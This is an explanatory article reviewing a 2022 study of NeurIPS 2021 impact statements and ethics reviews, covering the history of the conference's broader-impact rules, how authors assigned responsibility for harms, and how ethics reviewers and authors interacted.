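# Responsibility in NeurIPS Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews: The 2022 Study by Liu and Colleagues

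## How NeurIPS came to ask authors about harm, 2018 to 2021

In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues studied how machine learning researchers write about the harm their work might do. They read 231 impact statements (passages on a paper's possible effects on society) and 96 ethics reviews (written assessments of papers that another reviewer had flagged), all from the 2021 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest machine learning conferences. They wanted to know how far researchers discuss negative effects when no rule requires it, whom researchers hold responsible for reducing those effects, and whether ethics reviewers get them to think further.

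The 2021 texts came from the second year of an experiment, and the rules had changed since the first. Reading the statements requires knowing those rules, because an author who writes "not applicable" may be dodging the question or may be following the organisers' instructions.

### Who decides on a NeurIPS paper

Machine learning researchers publish much of their important work at conferences rather than in journals, so acceptance at NeurIPS matters a lot. Under NeurIPS's *AC & SAC Guidelines* (2020), each reviewer took four to six submissions. An area chair oversaw about twenty papers, led the discussion among their reviewers and wrote a "meta-review" explaining the decision. Senior area chairs each supervised around seven area chairs and tried to keep their standards consistent. The program chairs, who run that year's paper selection, decided the final list with the senior area chairs.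 Neither reviewers nor area chairs could see who had written a paper. Liu and colleagues call the ordinary reviewers "original reviewers" to distinguish them from the ethics reviewers, who join later and only for flagged papers.

Before 2020 this process dealt with whether the work was correct, new and clear. The wider consequences of research were also outside the scope of institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that approve research on human subjects at American universities. An IRB protects the people who take part in a study by checking that the design keeps their risks low and that the expected benefits justify those risks. Under federal rules, the board should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. A board reviewing a face recognition study can therefore examine the consent forms but is not supposed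 to consider who will use the result. Much machine learning research involves no human subjects and never reaches a board.

In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) compared the NeurIPS requirement with IRBs and similar checks. IRBs review research before it begins, but consider only its direct effects. Funding bodies also step in early and do ask about effects on society, though the wording of their criteria mostly invites applicants to describe benefits. NeurIPS asked nearly everyone who submitted a paper about nearly every kind of impact, but only after the research was finished.

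Prunkl and colleagues also describe a discouraging precedent from Britain, where nanoscience researchers had to attach a list of risks to a grant application. Most listed minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews, the applicants said they had felt "out of their depth". Those who engaged more had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

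### The 2018 proposal and the 2020 requirement

The idea of using peer review to fill this gap came from *It's Time to Do Something*, a proposal by Hecht (2018) and eleven co-authors. It appeared in March 2018 on the blog of the Future of Computing Academy, a group of younger researchers within the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. Under the proposal, authors would have to discuss the negative consequences of their work as well as the positive ones, and those who left out the negative ones would risk rejection. Hecht also expected the change to encourage research and policy that alleviates the damage.

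Two years later NeurIPS adopted half of this. Its *Call For Papers* (2020) required all authors to include a statement of the work's potential broader impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and to cover both good and bad outcomes. The statement did not count toward the limit of eight content pages.

The organisers worked out the details as they went. In VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, said the statements would appear only in the final versions of papers, to protect authors' anonymity during review. But in its later answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) told them to include the section in the version for review. On the same page, it let authors whose work was very theoretical write that the discussion did not apply to them, and supplied a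 sentence they could use: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence."

People disagreed from the start about whose job this was. VentureBeat reported that Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute in Toronto complained that the policy would trivialise important issues, and suggested that corporate sponsors should have to share statements about their own impact on society. Deborah Raji, then at New York University's AI Now Institute, called the view that only specialists in ethics should evaluate a model's effects "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher". Prunkl and colleagues worried that asking each author about impact may suggest that the individual technical researcher is the best judge of it, when reducing harm takes many people with different kinds of knowledge.

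NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) included two new questions for reviewers. One was whether the authors had adequately addressed broader impact, which reviewers could answer with "yes", "no" or "only partially". The other was whether the submission raised ethical concerns, and reviewers had to keep their overall score independent of that answer. If the area chair shared a reviewer's concern, the paper could go to specialists.

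The specialists were a pool of 22 ethics reviewers with backgrounds in areas such as AI policy and fairness. According to the program chairs' account of this pilot, quoted in *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, thirteen papers went to the pool because they had both strong technical reviews and an ethics flag. The chairs rejected four of them on ethical grounds. They accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as rewriting the impact section or removing a problematic dataset. The other two were presumably accepted unchanged. The chairs did not say what was wrong with the four rejected papers, and Computational Complexity complained that outsiders who couldn't see the process had no way to tell a breach of professional ethics from a conclusion the reviewers disliked.

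### Rejection over the research, rejection over the statement

Liu and colleagues wrongly state that a paper could not be rejected solely on ethical grounds until 2021. Under the 2020 NeurIPS call for papers, "a submission may be rejected for ethical considerations" whatever its scientific quality. The call's examples include work that creates or reinforces unfair bias and work whose primary purpose is harm or injury. The chairs used this power in 2020. Only papers with strong technical reviews reached the ethics pool, so it is hard to see why else the four papers would have been rejected.

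What authors could not lose a paper over in 2020 was the statement alone. Asked whether a submission could be rejected solely on the basis of the Broader Impact section, NeurIPS answered no. A harmful dataset could sink a paper, in other words, and a lazy paragraph about the dataset could not. (The line is a little blurred for the conditionally accepted papers, since some of those authors did have to improve the paragraph before they could publish.)

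My best reconstruction of the slip would be that these two rules ran together.

 

Liu and colleagues cite the 2021 program chairs' announcement, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). The chairs write there that ethics reviews "will continue" and that they may reject papers on ethical grounds in extreme cases, but they do not suggest that this power was new. With this correction, a new threat of rejection cannot explain any difference in what authors wrote in the two years. NeurIPS used the power against one paper in 2021.

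### What authors did with the 2020 requirement

Three studies examined the first round, and several of the people behind them later worked on the 2022 study.

For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers anonymously online about the impact statements. Of these, 74% had submitted a paper. Among submitters, 83.8% said the co-authors wrote the statement without outside help, and a large majority spent less than two hours on it. More than 75% believed the statements had played no part in the decision on their paper. Almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge the statements, yet 43.2% felt confident or very confident that their own was adequate.

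Some respondents valued being made to reflect, while one wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others said they were not qualified for the task, and 92% wanted examples to work from. Abuhamad and Rheault recruited through Slack channels, email lists and social media and did not compare their respondents with NeurIPS authors in general, so the percentages are better taken as signs of a range of attitudes than as estimates for the whole field.

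The other two studies examined the statements themselves. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos sorted a sample of 300 by theme. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) reports the main counts: bias came up in 24% of the sample, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and labor in 6%. Some authors left out negative effects, mentioned them only briefly, or stated that there were none.

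Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest statement was "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3. To find authors who had opted out, the team read every statement of 60 words or fewer and counted 185, or 10% of the total. The rate was 25% in theory and 2% in applications. This gap is to be expected, since the organisers had allowed theorists to opt out. It is perhaps more surprising that authors did not opt out in the other 75% of theory papers.

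Ashurst and colleagues tested whether authors favoured good news by counting synonyms. Words close to "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and words close to "negative" 3.6 times. Words close to "strength" appeared 1.3 times, and words close to "limitation" 0.6 times. They call this a crude proxy, and it is, because a sentence about using a method in hospitals may be meant as praise without containing any of the listed words. Reading individual statements gives better evidence. Liu and colleagues, citing the 2022 version of the analysis, say it showed that authors often found ways to "deflect or downplay" the need to discuss negative effects.

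It is harder to say how much of this was evasion. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that incentives played a part, since authors had to write a statement but it did not have to meet any standard of quality, and a candid one could reflect badly on their work or their employer's. They also think some authors confused the task with the "broader impacts" section of a grant application, which is meant to advertise benefits.

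### The 2021 rules

The next year's program chairs had read the author feedback and followed the discussion at *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (2020), a conference workshop organized by Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to write about it. Beygelzimer and colleagues explain how the chairs responded.

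The chairs replaced the compulsory statement with a compulsory paper checklist, which covered reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact. One question asked whether the authors had discussed any potential negative societal impacts. Authors could answer "yes", "no" or "n/a", and a "no" alone was not a ground for rejection. The chairs wanted to draw attention to things authors might have missed without adding much work. They built the checklist into the paper template so that authors would see the questions while drafting. They also promised to tell reviewers to reward honesty about limitations and harms rather than punish it.

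In the checklist, the chairs asked only about negative impact. In place of the previous year's "balanced perspective", they listed examples of possible harms: disinformation, surveillance, unfairness, loss of privacy, security problems, and environmental damage from training huge models. They gave no separate reason for dropping positive impact. A plausible reason is that the previous year's statements had leaned towards benefits.

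Authors no longer needed a separate section either. They could put the discussion wherever it fitted best, which gave them the flexibility they had asked for and served the chairs' wish to tie the question more closely to the writing of the paper. Unlike in 2020, the discussion counted towards the page limit, so it competed for space with other material, such as another experiment. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to give priority to societal impacts in the extra room, but as Ashurst and colleagues observe, authors could still fill the ninth page with something else.

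The last change was a set of public ethics guidelines. In 2020 only the ethics reviewers received guidance on what to look for, so authors had to guess. *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) describes how a committee of machine learning researchers, AI ethicists and legal scholars turned that guidance into a public document after requests for more structure and transparency. One part covers the effects of the research on society, with prompts such as whether a method directly facilitates injury to living beings or could cause serious environmental damage. The other covers the conduct of the research, including consent, personal information and bias in data. Liu and colleagues report that, under the guidelines, authors should also discuss how to mitigate any harm they identify.

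By 2021, authors had much better instructions than the year before but were much less obliged to follow them. Liu and colleagues found some discussion of societal impact in 768 papers, about a third of those accepted.

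## What the 2021 impact statements said about who is responsible

Liu and colleagues used a computer program to find the 768 papers. In 2021, authors could discuss harm anywhere in a paper, so a search for a section headed "Broader Impact" would have missed many of these papers.

### How the team found and read the statements

The program searched the final version of every accepted paper for the first passage containing "broader impact", "broad impact", "societal impact", "social impact" or "negative impact". It copied the text from there to the next section heading, and Liu and colleagues treated that text as the impact statement. They searched supplementary PDFs in the same way. If the program found none of the phrases, they counted the paper as having no statement.

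By this count, 32.9% of accepted papers had a statement. About 81% of those had one in the main text and 29% had one in the supplement, so roughly one in ten had both. The median length in the main text was 113 words, down from 136 in 2020. The share of authors who wrote a statement fell more sharply, as Ashurst and colleagues found that only 10% had opted out in 2020.

Some of the other 1,566 papers may also have discussed harm, since an author can write about misuse or fairness without using any of the five phrases. To check, the team read 12 of these papers, picked at random, and found no discussion of societal impact. The closest any came was an introduction that mentioned a real-world application as motivation.

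Twelve papers are too few to rule out much. Suppose that 22% of the unselected papers did discuss societal impact. The chance that a random dozen would include none of them is 0.78 to the power of 12, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, then, the check still allows a miss rate of about 22%, or some 346 papers. Adding those would raise the share of papers with a statement from 33% to 48%. This is the worst case and not an estimate, and even then more than half of the accepted papers had no statement. (If the team had read 150 papers and found nothing, the limit would have fallen to 2%.)

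The program could also find a matching phrase in a paper that never discussed harm. The checklist question on harm contains the words "negative societal impacts", and Beygelzimer and colleagues encouraged authors of accepted papers to append their completed checklists. Liu and colleagues do not describe a step for excluding checklists, but they compared the program's output with the original PDFs for 72 papers and should have noticed if this happened often.

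To decide what to look for, each team member read a different batch of statements, 340 in all, and the team then met to discuss the themes they had noticed. The categories therefore came from the texts rather than from a theory chosen beforehand. The team then drew a random 30% of the statements, or 231, and recorded which themes appeared in them. With a sample this size, chance could move the largest of the percentages below by about five points either way.

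The coders' judgement is a source of error that is harder to measure. Liu and colleagues don't report how many people read each statement, or the inter-coder agreement, which is how often two people who read the same statement separately put it in the same category. This matters because some of the categories are similar. If an author warns users to take care when applying a method to a new problem, one coder might record that the author feels unable to prevent misuse, and another that the author is handing responsibility to the user.

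### Writing as if the harm were out of reach

The analysis is based on two concepts, agency and responsibility. Agency is whether authors seem to believe they can identify or reduce the harms of their work, and responsibility is whether they appear to take ownership of doing so. An author can have one without the other. For example, a researcher may think nobody can stop criminals from misusing a published method but still feel obliged to warn people. Another may know of an easy safeguard but consider it someone else's job.

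Liu and colleagues found that authors seemed to express a lack of agency in several ways. In 33 of the 231 statements (14%), authors wrote about "malicious", "adversarial" or "nefarious" users. Singh and colleagues, for example, worked on verification, which means proving that a neural network will behave as intended. They wrote that verification exposes a network's flaws, which can help people fix them but "can be exploited by an adversary". The misuses that authors raised were mainly deepfakes, fake news and surveillance, though some raised far graver ones, such as biochemical weapons.

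In 23 statements, authors traced the harm to what goes into a model, such as biased data or a biased older model. Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, who had worked on programs that learn by imitating an expert, wrote that harm could follow "if the expert's policy is flawed in the first place". The study gives these 23 statements as 14% of the total, but 23 of 231 is 10%. The team may have repeated the percentage for malicious users by mistake, or the percentage may be right and the count wrong, in which case the count should be 32 or 33.

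In 41 statements (18%), authors attributed the harm to uses outside the setting they had in mind. Chen, He and colleagues, who had developed a way to store videos as neural networks, wrote that people could use it "for a variety of purposes beyond our control".

That last phrase plainly states a lack of control. Most of the other examples are harder to read that way. When Beygelzimer and colleagues introduced the checklist, they gave "malicious or unintended uses" as an example of what authors might discuss, so an author who wrote about malicious users was answering the question. One of the study's examples of use outside the intended setting comes from Kim and Ye, who wrote that their method for removing noise from images might not work if the noise did not follow the kind of distribution they had assumed. This is an ordinary technical limitation that a user would want to know about, and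 it is little evidence of whether Kim and Ye felt able to prevent harm.

The counts also leave it unclear how common the pattern was. Liu and colleagues write that authors "frequently do not express agency", but one statement can belong to several categories, and they do not report the overlap. Depending on the overlap, between 41 (18%) and 97 (42%) of the statements showed at least one of the three signs. More than half showed none of them, whichever way one corrects the misprint.

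### Denying that there is much to answer for

The team read the next group of authors as denying that they needed to take any responsibility. The clearest cases are the 18 statements (7.8%) in which authors wrote that theoretical work has no societal impact. Song and colleagues, who had studied how large a simple neural network must be for training to succeed, wrote that "as a theoretical work" their paper would have no negative impact they could anticipate.

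The view is probably more common than 7.8%, because the sample contains only papers that mentioned the subject, and authors who held this view could leave the subject out. The view amounts to denial only if it is false. For a mathematical result several steps away from any product, "we do not anticipate any" may be an honest answer, and the organisers had explicitly accepted it from theorists the year before.

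Authors discussed positive effects in 84 impact statements (36%), the largest count for these statements, although the checklist asked only about negative effects. Liu and colleagues argue that this takes emphasis away from harm, but they also report that the "vast majority" of these authors discussed harms as well. Only two statements included a claim that the good would outweigh the bad. In one of them, Jacques and colleagues urged caution about malicious uses, then added that they believed "these AI advances will do more good than harm".

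So the 36% figure is weak evidence of denial. Liu and colleagues do not report how many authors wrote only about benefits, which is the number that would matter. Authors also had some reason to think they should discuss benefits, because Bengio and colleagues, who drafted the 2021 ethics guidelines, wrote that authors should set out the potential risks and benefits of their work.

The evidence on mitigation is stronger. Although the guidelines called for mitigation, authors proposed a way to reduce harm in only 26 of the 231 statements (11%) and had put one into practice in 5 (2.2%). At least 200 statements included neither.

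The proposals varied a lot in how useful they were. Park, Kim and colleagues had built a system that lets hospitals jointly train a model on chest X-rays, and they named specific settings that make it harder for an attacker to recover patients' data. Lee, Shin and Kim warned that people could use their algorithm to identify minorities and discriminate against them. They said someone should ensure that nobody can use the method for harmful purposes, but did not say who or how. Some authors had already acted. Patrick and colleagues, for example, were concerned about the environmental impact of training large video models, and their paper included an approximation that greatly reduces the computation.

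Authors who did not mention mitigation were not necessarily refusing responsibility. Someone who sees no harm in a theorem has nothing to mitigate, and Liu and colleagues do not report how many of the 231 statements identified a harm, which would be the proper base for the percentage. The program also stopped copying at the next section heading, so it would have missed any safeguard described elsewhere in the paper.

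Lack of space is another possible reason, but it explains less than one might expect. Accepted papers got an extra page for the final version, which is the version the team read. NeurIPS (2021) also allowed authors to put the discussion in the supplementary material where appropriate. Statements in the main text had a median length of 113 words, so most authors could have found room for another sentence.

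Habit and time pressure may explain more. In *That's important, but*, Do and Jiang (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists about the unintended consequences of their work. The interviewees generally thought it important to consider such consequences but rarely did so. The main obstacles were the lack of a formal process and an academic culture that rewards fast progress and publication. An author in this position may accept responsibility in principle but reach the submission deadline without having thought about a remedy.

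### Passing responsibility to someone else

Some authors agreed that someone should deal with the harm but named a party other than themselves. Liu and colleagues describe three such parties but give no counts, so readers cannot tell how common this was or which party authors named most.

Some authors placed responsibility on practitioners, the people who apply a method to a real problem. They argued that they could not predict harm without knowing the field in which someone would use their work. Seohong Park, Jaekyeom Kim and Gunhee Kim, for instance, wrote that practitioners "need to pay sufficient attention to various perspectives on their problems". Liu and colleagues note that these authors tended to ask for "caution" or "care" and give little further guidance.

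Other authors pointed to their subfield. Braverman and colleagues, who work on clustering (sorting data into groups of similar items), wrote that clustering has potential problems with fairness and privacy. They said their own paper should not add harm "beyond what is already known". Liu and colleagues see two claims in statements like this: that the paper makes nothing worse, and that the problem is too big for a single paper to fix. If each paper contributes only a little, the first claim can be true of every paper in a subfield even as the subfield becomes steadily more harmful. Some ethics reviewers also made the subfield argument.

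The third group given responsibility was future researchers. Bronskill and colleagues had found a way to reduce the memory needed by models that learn new tasks from a few examples. They wrote that "further study" of how to measure such models' uncertainty would be essential to minimise harm in real applications. Liu and colleagues interpret this as assigning that study to the research community as a whole. The statement could equally be a correct description of what nobody yet knew how to do.

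### Many hands

Passing responsibility along is an old problem in computing. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described it as the problem of "many hands". When many people contribute to a system that causes harm, it may be hard to find the faulty part or the person who should answer for it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, updated the argument for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022).

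Cooper and colleagues start from the view that a person is to blame for a harm if they helped cause it and were at fault in doing so. The causes are hard to identify when many people contribute. In machine learning, one group may define the task and collect the data, another may choose and train the model, and a third may monitor it in use. Bias can enter with the data and grow when developers select the "best" model by its average accuracy.

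Developers also build on models that others have trained. A large company may release a general-purpose language model, which a smaller firm then adapts for a specific job. If the adapted model treats some people unfairly, the smaller firm may have chosen the wrong model, or the large company may have failed to say what its model was for. Many people also worked on the released model, so the same problem arises in deciding which of them is responsible. Still, Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can address.

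The authors in the 2021 sample are near the beginning of this chain, and their statements fit the pattern well. Theorists and method builders pointed forward to practitioners, and people who trained on existing data pointed back to the data. Engineers seem to do much the same. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites interviews, published by Widder and Nafus in 2023, in which engineers took responsibility only for the components they directly controlled. The framework in *No One to Blame* (2026) lists conditions under which nobody can be held accountable for AI, including shared responsibility within an organisation and supply chains between organisations.

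Liu and colleagues say that their findings also support another of Nissenbaum's barriers, the habit of treating software bugs as inevitable. The support for this one is weaker, because authors wrote as if some misuse were inevitable, and criminals can misuse a program that has no bugs.

The involvement of many people could also be a good excuse. According to the ethics guidelines of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), real-world impact often comes from the cumulative progress of many papers, so it is hard to attribute to any one of them. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) contain the same passage. TMLR adapted its text from the NeurIPS guidelines and credits the committee that wrote them in 2021, so the authors in the sample may well have read something similar. If so, those who pointed to their subfield were partly repeating what the conference had told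 them.

An author who lacks control over a harm may still owe people an explanation. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain and justify its conduct to another, which can question it, judge it and perhaps impose a penalty. On this view, a society may hold people accountable for a harm they did not directly cause, for instance because they are best placed to explain it. For example, Braverman and colleagues cannot make all clustering fair, but they know better than most hospital engineers where their own algorithm is likely to fail.

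### The argument against neutrality

Liu and colleagues conclude that authors sometimes present their work as neutral, as if harm came only from what others do with it. They call this a "false dichotomy between design and deployment". They argue that researchers make choices that affect later use, and an author who attributes all harm to deployment has no reason to examine those choices.

The guidelines shared by TMLR and NeurIPS give examples of such choices. Researchers who want to demonstrate a general image classifier could test it by classifying bird species instead of people's ethnicity, without weakening the scientific point. Researchers who publish a new attack on AI systems can be expected to discuss defences, as is standard in computer security. When the application can't be separated from the contribution, as with a method for reconstructing a person's face from their speech, the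 authors have to ask whether the work is worth the harm.

The argument is persuasive for papers like these. It is less persuasive for a faster optimisation algorithm, which people will use for nearly everything and whose authors can do little to favour good uses over bad ones. Liu and colleagues accept that authors sometimes cannot foresee or reduce the consequences of their work. They do not estimate how many of the 231 statements came from such authors, which would have required reading the papers themselves with some knowledge of each field.

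They also suggest that the exercise could backfire, because an author who spends a paragraph explaining that the harm is outside their control may come to believe it more firmly. This is plausible, but Liu and colleagues did not test it and could not have done so with finished statements alone. A test would have to ask authors how responsible they felt before and after writing, and preferably compare them with authors who wrote nothing. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey of the 2020 round, some respondents valued having to reflect, which suggests the opposite, but that survey also had no earlier measurement for comparison.

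## What ethics reviewers asked for in 2021 and how authors replied

Ethics review comes closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than impact statements do, which nobody has to respond to. In an ethics review, an outsider questions the authors, the authors can reply, and the conference can penalise them. Liu and colleagues read all the public ethics reviews from 2021, together with the original reviews and the authors' replies.

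### From flag to decision

In 2021, every original reviewer had to answer yes or no to the question "Should this paper be sent for ethics review?" Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reprint the review form in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. Reviewers who answered yes could describe the problem and tick the expertise it called for, with options such as privacy, legal compliance and "I don't know", but neither was required.

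For 2021, NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers, many from outside machine learning, and aimed to assign two to each flagged paper. In the 2020 pilot, ethics reviewers saw only flagged papers with strong technical reviews. The 2021 organisers sent them every flagged paper, because they meant the reviews to be "educational, not prohibitive" and thought authors whose papers were weak could learn from them too.

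The ethics reviewers could not start until the original reviewers had finished. Authors therefore saw their technical reviews and scores first, on 3 August, and received the ethics reviews later, during a rolling discussion in which they could respond to new comments. By then, authors with poor scores had little reason to spend much time on an ethics reviewer's questions.

The area chair weighed both kinds of review. In the most serious cases, the ethics review chairs and program chairs took over and could make acceptance conditional on specific changes. Liu and colleagues note that these were the only cases in which anyone verified the changes before the paper was accepted. Other authors could promise a new paragraph and then leave it out, and later evidence is needed to show whether they kept such promises.

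### What the reviewers asked for

The study covers 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers. In 21 of the reviews (22%), the reviewer raised what Liu and colleagues call policy issues, which mostly meant missing documentation. For example, Safarani and colleagues used data from experiments on monkeys. They wrote that the work followed a protocol approved by local authorities but answered "N/A" to the checklist question about review boards, and the ethics reviewer asked what the protocol was. Missing impact statements also counted as policy issues.

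In 67 reviews (70%), the reviewer raised other issues, including bias, privacy, surveillance, the environment and questionable datasets. Some were harms the authors could easily have overlooked. For example, McIlroy-Young and colleagues had trained a program to recognise individual chess players by their moves. Their reviewer pointed out that marketers and police might want to identify people from their decisions in other areas of life.

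Reviewers asked authors to identify or discuss a harm in 49 reviews (51%) and to do something to reduce one in 26 (27%). Some reviews asked for both. One reviewer explicitly distinguished the two requests when reviewing MLP-Mixer, a new kind of image classifier designed by Tolstikhin and colleagues. The reviewer said they did "not have to 'fix'" the two problems raised in the review, but should be able to say how those problems affected their view of the model's value.

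Even when reviewers asked for mitigation, they were often asking for more text. Jeon and colleagues had demonstrated an attack that recovers private data. Their reviewer wrote that they should ideally publish a defence alongside it, or at least discuss more fully whether existing protections might help.

Only 11% of the impact statements proposed a way to mitigate harm, although the ethics guidelines called for one. Most ethics reviewers, whose job was to apply those guidelines, did not ask for one. An author who named a harm without proposing a mitigation had therefore usually done as much as a reviewer would have requested.

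Reviewers also requested additions far more often (64 reviews, or 67%) than removals (6 reviews, or 6%). The material they wanted removed included an example of an attack, the genders of the people in an imaginary dating scenario, and experiments that predicted whether a face was attractive. One reason for the imbalance is probably that a paragraph takes an hour to write, while a new experiment may take weeks. Another may be that ethics reviewers did not have to read the whole paper. NeurIPS reported that they found it hard to judge a paper without reading all of it, but had little time to do so.

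### A dataset that MIT had withdrawn

One of the six removals required substantial work. *Task-Agnostic Undesirable Feature Deactivation Using Out-of-Distribution Data* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to stop image classifiers from relying on irrelevant details, such as the background behind a bird. The researchers trained the classifier partly on unrelated images so that it would learn to ignore any features those images shared with the ones it had to classify.

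The version under review took unrelated images from a collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. According to Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020), MIT had deleted the collection after Abeba Birhane, a PhD student in Dublin, found offensive labels and slurs in it.

The ethics reviewer recommended that the authors stop using the dataset. They agreed to replace it and explained that they had used it "simply because OAT (published in ICLR 2021) had used it". OAT is a similar method that Lee, Park and colleagues presented in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) and tested with Tiny Images. Their paper passed peer review at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, and came out about six months after MIT withdrew the dataset.

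Park, Song and colleagues kept their promise by reporting results with other datasets, including photographs of house numbers, in the supplement to the published paper. Their impact statement is less thoughtful. They wrote that they expected no negative effect on society because the method "is a regularization technique" (a general aid to training), and they did not mention the dataset.

It is unclear how much harm the swap prevented, because neither method uses the labels of the unrelated images, so the classifier could not have learned anything from the slurs. The better argument for the swap is that each new paper using a withdrawn dataset makes the dataset look acceptable to the next team, which is how this team came to use it.

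The authors also kept CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard test sets whose images come from Tiny Images. An ethics reviewer of another paper did raise concerns about CIFAR-10, so the concerns authors had to address depended partly on who reviewed their paper.

### Reviewers who pointed to the subfield

Some authors had argued in their impact statements that a problem belonged to their whole subfield. In 14 of the 96 reviews (15%), the ethics reviewer likewise attributed the issue to a wider area of research, sometimes as a reason not to reject the paper. Chen, Li and Lin worked on programs that generate images of a requested kind. Their reviewer accepted that people could misuse such programs but thought the concern was not "particularly unique" to this type and should not prevent acceptance.

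Another reviewer made the same argument about datasets. Riquelme and colleagues had trained a very large image model on two datasets, JFT-300M and JFT-3B, whose use raised ethical questions. The reviewer called the datasets reasonably established and wrote that the question of using them "should not be assigned to a single set of authors".

This is a fair reason not to reject one paper. If a conference turned away one team for a practice it accepted from fifty others, the penalty would depend on luck. But a reviewer can make requests of authors without rejecting their paper. The argument also applies poorly to this case because both datasets were internal to Google and the authors worked there, so they were better placed than almost anyone else to ask how the company had collected the images.

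Other reviewers agreed that the problem was general but still expected the authors to deal with their part of it. When an original reviewer remarked that MLP-Mixer needed a lot of data, Tolstikhin and colleagues had in effect replied that every other approach did too. The ethics reviewer called their acknowledgement an "important first step" that did not address the core issues.

The reviewer of the chest X-ray system by Park, Kim and colleagues made a similar point. The reviewer wrote that the ethical issues came from the general technique of training across institutions, but that the authors should explain how the known privacy criticisms applied to their own work with health data. The published paper explains this in its passage on protective settings, but Liu and colleagues do not say whether the authors wrote that passage before or after the review. Comparing the submitted and final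 versions would show this, and doing the same for all 50 papers would have been a good test of whether ethics review changes anything.

### How authors replied

Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews. According to Liu and colleagues, when a review made suggestions, authors who replied were always open to adopting at least some of them.

A rate of 56 out of 56 was easy to achieve because an author counted as open after accepting one suggestion out of several, or after merely saying that they would try. Raman and colleagues, who had built a model that forecasts body language in conversations, disputed their reviewer's claim that they had ignored ethical issues. Their reply still counted because they also promised to expand the discussion to cover surveillance. It made sense for authors to agree whether or not the reviewer had persuaded them, since they were writing to people who could still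 influence the decision on their paper, and in most cases nobody would check what they did afterwards.

There were also fewer than 56 separate replies, because Liu and colleagues counted a response twice when authors wrote it to two ethics reviewers.

Authors who left the 40 reviews unanswered were not necessarily indifferent. They may have seen nothing to answer, since at least 26 of the 96 reviewers asked for neither an addition nor a removal.

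Many authors defended their work while agreeing to change it. Liu and colleagues describe four ways of doing so, and give each as a share of the 56 reviews with replies:

- **Positive consequences** (15, or 27%). Kim, Hong and Ro had developed a program that turns silent video of a speaker's lips into speech, which worried their reviewers because of surveillance. They answered that it could also help people who cannot produce a voice.
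- **Limiting** (12, or 21%). Authors narrowed the circumstances in which anyone should use the work. Zellers and colleagues wrote that they "actively do not want" people to use their video model in products.
- **Correcting** (11, or 20%). Authors told the reviewer that a statement about the paper was wrong.
- **Citing** (6, or 11%). Authors pointed to earlier work that had done the same thing, as with Tiny Images.

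Some of these defences have merit. A reviewer who has skimmed a paper may well need correcting, and an author who states what a model is not for has given users some information. The limit set by Zellers and colleagues is still weak, because once researchers have released a model, their wishes about its use do not bind anyone. The four counts add up to 44, so in at least 12 cases the authors replied without using any of these defences.

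### The authors missing from the sample

According to figures NeurIPS published for the whole process, the original reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions (2.9%). Of these, 250 received at least one ethics review, and ethics reviewers wrote at least 452 reviews in all. Authors replied to 140 of those reviews, or 31%, compared with 58% in the study's sample.

The gap comes from the way papers got into the sample. NeurIPS made the reviews of all accepted papers public, but published those of a rejected paper only if its authors opted in. Liu and colleagues say that this left out 215 rejected papers. (That is simply the 265 flagged papers minus the 50 in the sample, so it probably includes some papers that the authors withdrew and some that never received an ethics review.)

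If the 96 reviews in the study are among the organisers' 452, authors replied to 84 of the other 356, which stayed private. That rate, 24%, is less than half the rate for the reviews Liu and colleagues could read.

Low technical scores are the most likely explanation. In an experiment that year, the program chairs sent some papers to two separate committees and told authors to respond to each set of reviews independently. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that for 50 of these papers, the authors commented only on the copy with the higher average score. Some told the chairs that they would not spend time on a detailed response for the other copy. Authors who put less effort into answering technical reviewers when scores are low presumably do the same with ethics reviewers.

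The sample therefore almost certainly overstates how often authors engaged. It may also overstate how agreeable they were, but that is harder to tell because nobody outside the conference has read the other 84 replies.

Penalties were rare. NeurIPS accepted eight papers conditionally on ethical grounds and eventually accepted all eight in full. The chairs rejected one paper because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. They also rejected a paper in the separate datasets and benchmarks track, partly for ethical reasons.

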